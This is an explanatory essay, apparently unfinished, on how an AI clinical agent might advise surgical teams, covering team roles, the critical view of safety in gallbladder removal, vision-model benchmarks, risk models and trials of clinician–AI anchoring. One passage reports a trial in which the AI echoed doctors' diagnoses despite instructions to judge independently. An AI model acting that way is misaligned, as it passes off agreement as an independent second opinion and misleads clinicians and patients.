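# How an AI Clinical Agent Should Advise a Surgical Team Before and During an Operation

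## The surgical team, its decisions and the AI agent that would advise it

A clinical agent for surgery is AI software that follows a patient's case and operation and gives the surgical team information, warnings or recommendations, but does not operate. It might compare the surgical plan with the patient's scans the day before, answer an anaesthetist's question about a dose during the operation, or warn a surgeon who is about to cut the wrong structure. Its designers have to decide what role it takes in the team, what the team should agree about it beforehand, when and how it interrupts, and how much its advice should count against human judgement. Surgeons have already used narrower AI tools during operations. Landymore (2026), in *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery*, reported that neurosurgeons in London had used one while removing a tumour from the base of a man's brain.

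Surgeons perform about 310 million operations a year worldwide, with almost 50 million complications and 1.4 million deaths. Marco Zenati, a heart surgeon at Harvard, gave these figures in a lecture abstract for *The First Workshop on Hybrid Human-Machine Learning and Decision Making* (2023) at ECMLPKDD, a European machine-learning conference. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* (Ahmed, Othman and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number of operations but 4.2 million deaths within 30 days. The death counts probably differ because some patients who die within a month of an operation die of other causes. By either count, preventing a small share of the harm would help many people.

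### Who is in the room, and how an operation runs

Keyhole removal of the gallbladder (laparoscopic cholecystectomy), one of the most common operations, illustrates how a surgical team divides its work. The surgeon works with long instruments through a few small cuts and watches the inside of the abdomen on a screen. An assistant usually holds the camera and pulls tissue aside, and sees the same image. The anaesthesia clinicians, at the patient's head, keep the patient unconscious and stable. They monitor heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen, and decide on drugs, fluids and transfusions. The scrub nurse stands at the table in sterile clothing, passes instruments and counts needles and swabs. The circulating nurse works outside the sterile area, fetching equipment, making calls and keeping the record. Heart surgery teams also include a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine.

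The decisions begin well before the operation. The surgeon and patient decide whether to operate, and the surgeon plans the approach from scans, blood tests and the patient's history. On the day, the team holds a time-out, a pause before the first incision to confirm the patient, the procedure and the plan. The surgeon then makes the incisions and works toward the organ, which may take up much of the operation, though a small slip here usually does little harm. A few critical steps follow in which a small slip can do serious harm. The last stage is closure, when the nurses count the instruments and swabs, the surgeon closes the wounds, and the anaesthetist wakes the patient and hands over to the recovery staff. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* treats all this as a single process, from choosing the patient to care after the operation.

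The time-out is part of a longer safety checklist from the World Health Organization. Ahmed and colleagues report that after hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, complications among inpatients fell from 11% to 7% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements over the same period may have contributed. Still, the checklist needed no software, and anyone who proposes an AI agent has to show that it adds something to a structured conversation.

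### Why advice here differs from advice in an office

A surgeon in mid-operation cannot reread a recommendation, check its source or call a colleague as easily as a doctor in an office can. The surgeon has both hands on instruments, cannot touch a keyboard without breaking sterility, and has to look away from the patient's anatomy to read text. If an artery is bleeding, there may be only seconds to act. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* lists time limits, uncertainty, cognitive bias and fatigue from repeated decisions among the things that impair surgical judgement, and an operation can easily involve all of them at once.

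No one in the operating room has all the information. The surgeon can see the tissue but has to ask about the trend in blood pressure. The anaesthetist can see the trend but may not be able to see what is causing it. The circulating nurse may be the only one who knows that the blood everyone is counting on has not arrived. Useful advice may therefore be as simple as telling one team member what another already knows.

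That transfer has a drawback. In *AI Coach / AI for Decision Making in Surgery*, the slides of the lecture mentioned above, Zenati (2023) describes a surgeon who holds the steps of the procedure in working memory, the small store of what a person is using at the moment, and argues that an interruption wipes them out. An adviser that speaks up also interrupts the surgeon. The slides include a heart surgery case in which the team made an error involving protamine, a drug that reverses blood thinning. Before the error, a stress measure derived from the anaesthetist's heartbeat stood at 37, against a normal value below 2.5, and only the anaesthetist was overloaded. Afterwards, the workload of all three monitored team members rose together. This is one case, and heartbeat patterns are a rough gauge of mental load, but it illustrates how one member of a team can be overwhelmed while the others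 carry on undisturbed.

The last difference is that some surgical acts cannot be undone. A doctor can stop a prescription the next morning, but a surgeon who has cut through the wrong duct can only try to repair it.

### The duct that surgeons mistake for another

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct (the common bile duct), which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon closes the cystic duct and the cystic artery with clips and cuts through both, but must leave the main duct intact.

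Fat and scar tissue can hide both tubes, and inflammation can stick them together. In most major injuries, according to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, the surgeon mistakes the main duct, or a stray duct from the right side of the liver, for the cystic duct, then clips and divides it. An older review, *Biliary Complications Postlaparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cites a report that attributed 97% of such injuries to a visual illusion and only 3% to faulty technique. This matters a good deal for the design of an adviser, because a surgeon under this illusion has no reason to ask for help.

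*Scale and Safety* reports that the injury is rare, occurring in 0.08% to 0.3% of keyhole gallbladder removals. But its effects on the patient are severe. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* lists repeated procedures, complex reconstruction of the ducts, recurrent infection and shorter survival among the consequences.

The surgeon Steven Strasberg introduced the check meant to prevent it, the critical view of safety, in 1995. Before clipping or cutting anything, the surgeon should meet three conditions:

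1. The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the liver and the duct that drains the liver, is clear of fat and other tissue.
2. The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the surface by which it clings to the liver.
3. Two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder.

The reasoning is that the main bile duct does not run into the gallbladder. Once the area is clear and the surgeon can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, they should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The surgeon therefore does not have to identify the duct by its appearance.

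Surgeons cannot obtain this view in around 10% of operations, according to *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*. Strasberg's later advice for those cases, from 2019, is to try for secure identification, recognise when conditions have become too dangerous for it, and then finish with a safer "bailout" procedure, such as removing only part of the gallbladder. Recognising the danger takes the most judgement, because no list of conditions can establish when another ten minutes of dissection will do more harm than good.

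Gallbladder removal is about as favourable a test case for a clinical agent as surgery offers. A camera already records what the surgeon sees, the decision comes at a definite moment, and surgeons have agreed on a written standard for it. Many other surgical decisions have none of these advantages, so success with gallbladder removal would not automatically transfer to them.

### What separates a clinical agent from other devices

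Operating rooms already have many machines that inform or warn the team. A monitor alarm sounds when one measurement crosses a limit, whether the cause is bleeding or a sensor that has slipped off a finger. A static decision-support rule uses the patient's record and may remind the team of a clot-prevention drug or recommend a transfusion below a certain blood count. Zenati calls such systems static because their output does not change with use. A navigation display shows where things are. The EU-funded HoloSurge project, described in CORDIS's *Bridging the gap in surgical decision-making*, merges different kinds of scan into a three-dimensional hologram of the patient's anatomy, which the surgeon then interprets.

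At the far end, an autonomous robot does the surgical work itself. Ahmed and colleagues report that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot stitched together pieces of pig bowel in a laboratory about as precisely as expert surgeons do. With the da Vinci machines that many hospitals call surgical robots, however, a surgeon controls every movement and the machine passes it on to the instruments.

A clinical agent draws on several sources at once, follows the case as it develops, chooses what to tell each person, and never touches the patient. During a gallbladder removal, an alarm would report falling blood pressure and a navigation display would outline the ducts. An agent might tell the surgeon that the third condition of the critical view is not yet met, and that the preoperative scan showed an unusual duct on the right. The distinction between these tools and an agent is not sharp, because a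 display that colours part of the screen red to mean "do not cut here" is already giving advice.

### From fixed rules to a "hybrid" system

Hospitals built the first kind of decision support on top of electronic patient records, mostly for prescribing. Zenati's slides list familiar complaints about it: uncertain clinical benefit, medical knowledge that goes out of date unless someone maintains it, and alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after many useless ones. Another kind analyzes live video of the operation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022) described an early clinical study that ran several video-analysis models during gallbladder removals, including one that judged the critical view. Because the researchers designed the study so that the software would not interfere with standard care, the study could show that the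 technology runs in an operating room but not whether surgeons benefit from it.

In a lecture in Turin on 22 September 2023, Zenati proposed a surgical "Hybrid Decision Support System". AI models fed with live data from the operation would make up for weaknesses in human decision making, and the team would combine their output with human intuition. One stated reason is that mistakes of diagnosis and judgement are the second most common cause of preventable harm to surgical patients, and surgeons name lapses in judgement as the most common cause of their major errors. Another is that surgeons make complex decisions under time pressure and uncertainty, influenced by emotion and mental shortcuts, while the body of medical facts grows far beyond what one person can hold in mind. Zenati's group was also developing an "AI coach" to watch how the team works together.

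These reasons show that surgeons err, often under strain, but not that software would err less or on different cases, and a hybrid needs at least one of those to be true. The proposal also leaves open how to combine machine output with intuition when the two conflict, which is where a hybrid is hardest to design. Zenati did warn of loss of skill, deliberate attacks on the software, and a problem that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described in 2017: as an automated system becomes more reliable, its human overseers notice less and get worse at taking over.

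The idea soon received EU funding through TANGO, a project on hybrid decision making. TANGO began in October 2023 under Andrea Passerini of the University of Trento, who had also co-chaired the Turin workshop. One of its uses is to support surgical teams, and Surgical Science, a company that makes training simulators, contributes a simulator for operations inside blood vessels. By March 2025, according to CORDIS's *It takes two to tango*, the project had designed its software platform and was still preparing its trials.

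### What AI can recognise in surgical video

An agent that is to warn about a duct must first pick it out on the screen. Most published tests start with something easier. Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, a study led from the University of Chicago, asked models to name the instruments visible in single frames of surgical video. They counted a frame as correct only if the list was exactly right, with nothing missing and nothing extra. On a public set of gallbladder operations with six kinds of instrument, the results in March 2026 were these:

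| System | Trained on gallbladder videos for the test | Frames exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, a general model with open weights | yes | 83% |
| YOLOv12-m, a small object detector | yes | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 52% |
| Answering "grasper and hook" every time | – | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 31% |
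| Gemma 3 27B | no | 7% |

Neurosurgery was harder. On video of operations through the nose to the base of the skull, with 31 kinds of instrument, the best system, the small detector, scored 55%. People without clinical experience learned to label the same instruments almost perfectly after brief training. Skobelev and colleagues conclude that greater scale alone will not remove some of these obstacles. Their main evidence is that when they enlarged the trainable part of one model about 500-fold, it reached 99% on the operations it had trained on but stayed below 40% on new ones. This is good evidence that 53 training operations were too few, but weaker evidence about whether better general models would help. The table suggests they would, since Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training for the test, scored ten times as high as the untrained Gemma. However, the gallbladder videos are public,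 so some models may already have been trained on them. The team could not try the commercial models on the neurosurgical videos, which are private.

A model that can name a grasper may still judge anatomy poorly. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had 17 general and medical models grade the critical view of safety and compared the grades with those of human annotators. The best model scored 0.08 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. One model got 71% of its grades right by repeating the most common grade for each condition. GPT-4o-mini often marked conditions as met when the annotators had scored them low, a more dangerous mistake because it could falsely reassure a surgeon who is about to apply a clip. But the only two commercial models tested were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small, so these scores are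 weak evidence about the strongest systems at the end of 2026.

Systems built for this task do much better. *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment* (Xu, Luo and Chen, 2026) describes one that works in steps. Software first outlines the organs and instruments in a frame and records their relative positions. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, then answers a series of small questions about them, with a confidence for each answer. Finally, a language model weighs the answers and judges each of the three conditions, with written reasons. The system reached a balanced accuracy of 81.4%, which is the average of its success rates on frames where a condition holds and on frames where it does not, so guessing would score 50%. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison scored 74.8%, and a 2022 model reviewed by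 Ahmed and colleagues scored 72%, though on different data. An average error rate of nearly one in five is still high for a check made before an irreversible cut, but the test used single recorded frames, and a surgeon can move the camera or lift the tissue and look again.

General models do better at operative reasoning, which covers questions about why a surgeon performs a manoeuvre. *SurgAtlas* (2026) compared a fairly small model trained on surgical video with larger general ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 family was about ten points ahead in operative reasoning, while the surgical model led in every other broad category. Skobelev and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds, with a general model that hands visual tasks to small specialised ones. Neeraj Mainkar, Skobelev's co-author, says in Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* that he expects such systems to support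 the surgeon, who remains "the accountable decision-maker". A surgical team would need to know that the general model can build on a specialised model's mistake. If the specialised model labels the main bile duct as the cystic duct, the general model may reason correctly from that label and produce a fluent, convincing case for cutting it.

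## What role the agent should take in the team

An agent that can recognise the cystic duct on a screen could colour the duct green, wait for the surgeon to ask about it, or speak up when the surgeon reaches for the wrong tube. The possible roles differ in who starts the exchange and what the agent may do in it. The table applies these two distinctions to gallbladder removal.

| Role | Who starts the exchange | What the agent may do | Example |
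|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | nobody, since it is always on | show | colours the area where cutting is dangerous |
| On-demand assistant | a team member | answer | reports whether the scan showed an unusual duct |
| Proactive adviser | the agent | warn or recommend | warns that a third structure enters the gallbladder |
| Coach | usually the agent | comment on how the team works together | suggests that the surgeon brief the anaesthetist |
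| Required check | the agent or a rule, at a critical step | hold up the next step | calls for a pause before the first clip |

Informing the surgeon also differs from recommending an action. Saying "a third structure enters the gallbladder" leaves the decision with the surgeon, while "do not clip yet" comes close to making it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in medical emergencies, reports that some researchers now favour information because recommendations can make clinicians rely too heavily on the software and feel less in control. It cautions that little is known about how well this works under time pressure. Information alone requires more thought from the surgeon, who has little attention to spare when an artery is bleeding.

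### From a display to a required pause

A passive display adds information to the image the surgeon is already watching. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes GoNoGoNet, a model trained on experts' markings of where it is safe to dissect around the gallbladder. It overlays safe and dangerous zones on the image in colour. Such a display doesn't interrupt anyone, but it has to be right almost all the time and keep up as the camera and tissue move. It can also fail without anyone noticing. A surgeon concentrating on the tip of an instrument may miss a change of colour elsewhere, or may assume an unmarked area is safe when the software has failed to recognise what is there.

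An on-demand assistant waits for a question. The surgeon might ask about the scan, or the anaesthetist might ask when the patient last took a blood thinner. The agent has to understand the question in a noisy room, find the answer, and say when the record does not contain one. A surgeon in sterile gloves would not have to go through someone else. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (2026) describes the delays today when surgeons must ask the circulating nurse to work their devices. Looking something up in the record has the same problem. But an on-demand assistant helps only when the team knows it is missing information, so it would not help a surgeon who has unknowingly mistaken one duct for another.

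The agent sometimes has to speak before the surgeon asks for advice. To warn a surgeon who is about to place a clip, for example, it must recognise the anatomy, know that clipping comes next, and judge that the danger justifies an interruption, all early enough to be useful. Mascagni and colleagues point out that the further ahead a model predicts, the more time the team has to act, but the more ambiguous the signs become. Researchers have so far tested such predictions only on selected recordings of past operations. A proactive agent can cause alert fatigue. Its silence can also mislead, because a team that has come to expect warnings may take the absence of one as approval of the next cut.

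An agent acting as a coach watches the people more than the anatomy. It might notice that a surgeon has struggled with scar tissue for twenty minutes without telling the anaesthetist, and suggest a short briefing. A group at the University of Bern developed the StOP? protocol for such briefings, in which the surgeon pauses to summarise progress, explain the next steps and invite concerns. Mascagni and colleagues report that studies have linked the protocol with better communication, and that software has begun to detect from sound and video whether a briefing took place. *Understanding Delay Awareness and Mitigation Mechanisms through an Iterative Design and Evaluation* (Zellner, Sarcevic and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar effort to alert teams treating badly injured patients to delays, using prototypes. A coach needs microphones and cameras trained on the staff, which some will dislike,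 and a definition of good teamwork, which is harder to supply than the equipment.

A model from the TANGO project illustrates the difficulty. In *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded Interaction Graphs*, De Luca, Longa and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 14 simulated knee replacements. They cut each recording into 15-second windows, noted who spoke and in what tone, and linked each speaker to everyone else in the room. From three minutes of this data, their model predicts whether the operation will be slow, medium or fast. It then searches for the smallest change in who speaks, or how, that would make it predict a faster operation. The model scored 70% on a measure that gives each speed category equal weight, about ten points more than the simplest alternative. However, only two of the operations were slow and only two were fast.

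De Luca and colleagues noticed that operations often slowed down when surgeons talked with colleagues who were not directly involved in the current step. A coach that acted on this pattern would encourage the surgeon to talk to fewer people, and the surgeon might then not hear from the circulating nurse that the blood has not arrived. The conversations may not have caused the delays either, because some of the teams consisted of trainees, who may both talk more and operate more slowly. The researchers acknowledge that operating time only approximates how well a team performs.

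An agent has the most power over the operation when it acts as a required check. Since it does not touch the instruments, that power has to come from a rule the team accepts, such as that the scrub nurse does not hand over the clip applier until someone has confirmed the critical view of safety. Some compulsion may be justified. Mascagni and colleagues cite audits of operation videos in which surgeons correctly achieved the critical view in only 9% to 16% of gallbladder removals. Since surgeons can obtain the view in most operations, many probably went ahead without it, although the auditors may also have applied a stricter standard.

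Surgeons have already tried a compulsory pause without software. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* describes a study in which Mascagni's group introduced a "5-second rule" that required surgeons to stop and assess the view. Afterwards the views were better and surgeons chose bailout procedures more often. An agent would have to improve on this. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* recommends pausing on entering the abdomen, before dissecting the hepatocystic triangle, before clipping and cutting, and when the anatomy becomes unclear. A fixed rule can cover the first three because they come at known steps. An agent might do better at the fourth, because a surgeon absorbed in the dissection may be slow to notice that the anatomy has become unclear.

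Requiring the team to pause has its own dangers. If an artery is bleeding and the surgeon needs to clip it at once, the pause could harm the patient, so the team must be able to skip it. If nearly every operation passes the check, the team may stop taking it seriously. Mascagni and colleagues make a similar point about the World Health Organization's checklist, whose effect depends on whether teams take part in earnest. Systems that judge the critical view also still make far too many errors to decide alone whether a surgeon may continue. It would be safer to tie the pause to the surgical step rather than to the agent's assessment, and let the agent give its reading during the pause.

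### What surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses want

Few surgeons have experience with AI in any of these roles. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons in 19 countries for *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* They found that 79.2% had never used AI tools during surgery, and only one surgeon used them often. Yet 86.8% agreed that such tools could improve surgical performance, and 75.5% felt confident about relying on clinically validated tools. When asked to rank three reasons for using AI during surgery, more than half put safety first, ahead of confidence and decision support.

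The researchers then showed the surgeons pairs of still images from robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus. One image in each pair was plain and the other had an AI overlay. The surgeons rated the usefulness of five functions from 1 to 5:

| Function | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 | 0.54 |
| Detecting structures at risk | 4.45 | 0.72 |
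| Assistance from a vision-language model | 3.94 | 0.97 |
| Guidance on decisions | 3.51 | 1.15 |
| Recognising the current step | 3.36 | 1.11 |

The top two functions' lead over the other three was statistically significant. The surgeons also largely agreed about anatomy but were divided over decision guidance. Badaloni and colleagues conclude that developers should begin with anatomy and risk, and offer decision guidance and step recognition as optional or on-demand features.

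That is a reasonable reading of what surgeons want to see on the screen, but it does not settle the agent's role, because the surgeons rated kinds of information rather than ways of delivering it. An agent could warn about a structure at risk by colouring it on the screen, by answering a question or by interrupting. Step recognition scored low, and a surgeon hardly needs software to announce that the dissection has begun, but an agent that offers advice unprompted has to recognise the step to decide when to speak.

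The survey has other limits. Recruitment began at a single course on minimally invasive surgery of the stomach and oesophagus, and participants then passed the questionnaire on to their teams, so surgeons interested in new technology were probably overrepresented. Most respondents had never used the tools they were asked about, and still images cannot show how it feels to work with an overlay that flickers or lags. The researchers found no significant difference between novices and experts, but with only 15 to 21 surgeons in each group they could easily have missed one. While 90.6% of respondents thought AI assistance would benefit trainees and fellows, only 69.8% thought it would benefit consultants, who made up most of the sample.

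Anaesthetists are used to machines that do more than advise. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 68.2% of respondents had come across ventilators that adjust themselves. While 94.7% were willing to use AI decision support, 81.4% feared that clinicians would in time accept its recommendations without reflection. The organisers emailed nearly 39,000 people, but only 510 completed the questionnaire, and many of the questions concerned intensive care. The results are therefore a better guide to what enthusiasts worry about than to the views of anaesthetists in general.

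The evidence on nurses is thinner. Ye and Huang (2025), in *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among operating room nurses*, combined six studies with 1,197 participants. On average, 85.9% expected AI and robotic nursing to reduce their workload, and 28.3% expected robots to replace nurses. The pooled odds ratios deserve little weight because they entered 100 people per group for every study, although the actual studies ranged from 3 to 624 nurses. The study of three nurses is the most relevant here: most strongly agreed with AI safety alerts during operations. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* includes an American interview study in which 11 nurses were open to AI help when handing over patients after surgery. These answers give little idea of whether a scrub nurse would welcome an agent that contradicts the surgeon or relies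 on the nurse to enforce a pause.

### Whether the agent is a member of the team

*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* opens with an imagined brain operation in 2030, in which an AI system suggests a course of action and part of the team disagrees. The scene treats the system almost as a colleague. The argument for doing so is that the agent has information others in the room lack, and teams work better when members with such information speak up, so the agent should have a voice as a member of the team.

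Information in operating rooms does not always reach the people who need it. In robot-assisted surgery the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient, and *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* reports that five teams found communication harder as a result. They relied on the assistant surgeon to carry messages between the console and the anaesthesia staff. One assistant, who had not been passing information on, resolved to do so in future. An agent connected to both the camera and the monitors could carry some of these messages. *Rethinking Health Agents* (2026) proposes a similar role in healthcare generally, with AI as a mediator that brings together people's understandings of a situation without displacing their authority.

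However, "information" includes both facts and interpretations. If the agent reports that the blood has not arrived, someone can check this. If it reports that the tube on the screen is the main bile duct, it is interpreting an image that the surgeon can also see, and it may be wrong. The argument is much stronger for facts, although interpretations are what might prevent the worst injuries.

Reasonable evidence supports the claim that teams do better when people speak up. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (*Frontiers in Science*, 2026) notes that teams with poor, unstructured communication have more complications and deaths. It also warns that catastrophes can happen when surgeons see themselves as the sole decision-maker and ignore colleagues' concerns. But this evidence is about people. A junior nurse who challenges a senior surgeon risks embarrassment,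 and so will probably do it only when fairly sure, which gives the surgeon a reason to listen. An AI agent faces no such risk, so its designers have to build in restraint about when it speaks.

Adding an AI agent to the team also does not guarantee a better decision. The same article cites evidence that people working with AI perform better than people without it but worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone, with the worst results on decision tasks.

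Even if both premises hold, they support only allowing the agent to speak up, which does not require making it a member of the team. Surgical teams heed alarms without regarding the monitor as a colleague. Membership would add the expectations that others are obliged to listen to the agent and that it can be held accountable for what it said, and the objections concern these expectations.

One objection is that the agent bears no responsibility. If a surgeon follows bad advice and cuts the wrong duct, the patient may hold the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer to account, but not the software. In the survey by Theilen and colleagues, only 41.6% of respondents thought responsibility and liability were clear. The agent's advice can still be useful, just as a blood-pressure reading is, but a named person has to answer for how the agent is set up and used. Mascagni and colleagues prefer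 to treat current systems as a new class of medical device, which keeps them under established rules for managing risk.

A surgeon also cannot easily question an agent as they would a colleague. Language models can now answer follow-up questions, which weakens this objection, but a fluent answer may still rest on a mistaken label for the duct, and the surgeon cannot ask the agent to feel the tissue. *Unveiling the Algorithm* argues that the whole team needs to understand what a system is flagging and why, and suggests pictures that highlight the part of the image behind an alert. Such a picture would help a surgeon notice that the agent was looking at the wrong tube, but would help less if the agent was looking at the right tube and had misidentified it.

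The objection that I find hardest to answer is that authority may shift without anyone deciding that it should.

 

Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Decision Making*, studied this in teams that treat badly injured children. They reviewed videos of 12 resuscitations and reanalysed 27 interviews with team members using actor-network theory, which holds that tools and documents shape events as well as people do. They found that agency, the power to influence what happens next, can shift within a team during an emergency. They also suggested that AI decision support, like the introduction of clinical guidelines, may change how clinicians train and what they learn to look for in a patient.

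The study is small, and the clinicians were describing systems they imagined. Surgical teams also usually have a settled plan and a clear leader, which an emergency team may lack. They are most like emergency teams when an operation goes wrong. If the agent tells the anaesthetist about heavy bleeding before the surgeon has mentioned it, the anaesthetist may begin to direct the response. That could save time but also leave two people giving orders.

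A surgical team need not lose authority by taking advice from an AI agent. *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, a study of two Danish hospitals, found that AI changed professional expertise more than it reduced it, as staff learned when to trust, question or override a suggestion. Surgical teams would probably have to learn this in simulation, because a surgeon usually has less time to deal with a bleeding artery than radiology staff have to examine an image.

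The *Frontiers in Science* article proposes that AI should offer the surgeon several options, each with a probability of success and a margin of uncertainty. The surgeon would choose or modify one, and the system would then send instructions to the rest of the team. This keeps the chain of command clear, partly by restricting operational information to the main decision-makers. But the article also calls for AI to help other team members speak up with evidence, and a nurse cannot cite evidence that only the surgeon has seen. The system could meet both aims by giving everyone the facts relevant to their work and sending recommendations only to the person making the decision.

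## What the agent should do before the operation

Before the first incision, the agent should advise on the plan and agree with the team on how it will behave during the operation. Its advice should cover whether the patient should have the operation, which procedure to choose, and which complications to prepare for. For a patient with gallstones and weak kidneys, the agent might estimate the risk of kidney injury. It might also agree to warn the surgeon if it sees a third structure entering the gallbladder.

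### How software estimates a patient's risk

A risk model compares a patient with earlier patients whose outcomes are known. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes one trained on data from 84,455 adults who had surgery under general anaesthesia at a hospital in St. Louis. Its inputs include the patient's age, illnesses, vital signs, recent laboratory results and planned procedure. The model combines a series of simple decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, to produce a probability. A clinician might see a 4.5% chance of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and a list of the facts that contributed most to it.

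The model scored an AUROC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury on 16,891 patients not used in training. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the complication than to a random patient who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. A model with a high AUROC can still give many false warnings when the complication is rare, and only 1.9% of these patients died. If a hospital chose a cut-off that flagged 80% of the patients who died and 15% of those who survived, the model would flag about 15 who died and 147 who survived out of every 1,000 patients. About nine in ten flagged patients would therefore survive.

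Designers also have to choose how to present the figure. Most clinicians in the St. Louis focus groups said that confidence intervals would overwhelm them, so the display omitted the intervals. As a result, an estimate based on thousands of similar patients looks as reliable as one based on a handful. A Danish model called AID-SURG, which predicts death within a year of bowel cancer surgery, can instead sort patients into four risk groups, from under 1% to over 15%, each with a matching package of preparation. Groups are easier to act on, but they assign different packages to a patient at 14% and another at 16%.

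Clinicians also want to know whether a model works outside the hospital that built it. Rohatgi and Mathur (2026), in *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, cite a review of 103 prediction tools, only 13% of which had been tested on outside data. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* reports that clinicians used MySurgeryRisk less often than an older calculator because many hospitals had validated the older one. They did so even though they had to fill in the calculator by hand, while MySurgeryRisk takes its data automatically from the patient's record. The developers have since rebuilt their model with data from several centres.

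### More agreement, but no clear gain in accuracy

Even an accurate model is useful here only if it helps clinicians judge risk better. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (Fritz et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of this, Periop ORACLE. Eighty-nine anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists, working outside the operating room, reviewed the records of 5,071 surgical patients. They rated each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of kidney injury within seven days, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Reviews were randomly assigned to be done with or without the model's predictions. They were part of a larger trial of remote support, reported in *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care*. The reviews took place early in the operation, but judging risk from a record is much the same task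 the day before.

| Measure | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, death (1 = perfect) | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with the model, kidney injury | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy for death (AUROC) | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Accuracy for kidney injury (AUROC) | 0.734 | 0.688 |

Clinicians who saw the model's predictions agreed with it more, but neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant. Rohatgi and Mathur attribute this to anchoring, meaning that the clinicians stayed too close to their own first predictions. Anchoring can be only part of the explanation, because clinicians who had ignored the model would not have agreed with it more. The model may also have been less accurate on these patients than on the earlier ones, and a five-step scale loses some of the detail in a percentage.

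The trial does not rule out a useful benefit either. In the protocol, Fritz and colleagues set 0.07 as the smallest gain in accuracy that would matter to clinicians. The 95% confidence intervals include gains of that size for both death (−0.070 to 0.097) and kidney injury (−0.003 to 0.091). Only 98 patients died, so the estimate for death was especially imprecise. Still, a hospital that introduces an agent should not take growing agreement with it as a sign that decisions are improving.

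### Whether the clinician or the agent should go first

If a surgeon sees the agent's estimate of 12% before thinking about the patient, the surgeon's own estimate will probably land near 12%. Asking for the surgeon's estimate first avoids this, but it takes longer and the surgeon may then defend that estimate. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who gave their own opinion first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% after. The AI alone scored 87%.

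The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which counts against the common advice that the human should always go first. However, the AI was better than the unaided doctors on these cases, so being drawn toward its answer usually helped. It would do harm if the AI had misjudged the patient. Even among doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI.

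Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases where the AI worked first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. This rose to 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers, even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently. A surgeon who types in a plan and asks for a second opinion may therefore get an answer that is closer to a repeat of that plan than to an independent opinion.

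A second opinion is more useful when it is independent. If a surgeon and an agent each overlook a danger in 10% of patients, and their oversights are unrelated, both will overlook it in only 1%. If the agent copies the surgeon, the figure stays at 10%. Real oversights are partly related because both rely on the same record, so the figure would fall between 1% and 10%. For a major decision, such as whether to operate, it seems best for the surgeon and the agent each to commit to an estimate before seeing the other's, and then discuss any large difference. For routine preparation, such as deciding who needs a kidney test, the agent could give its view first to save time.

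### "But she is bleeding!"

Treatment for cancer patients is often planned by a tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet, usually in a hurry. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal surgery multidisciplinary team approach* (Murtada, Kayali and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 Cancer Research UK study in which tumour boards discussed about half of the patients for two minutes or less.

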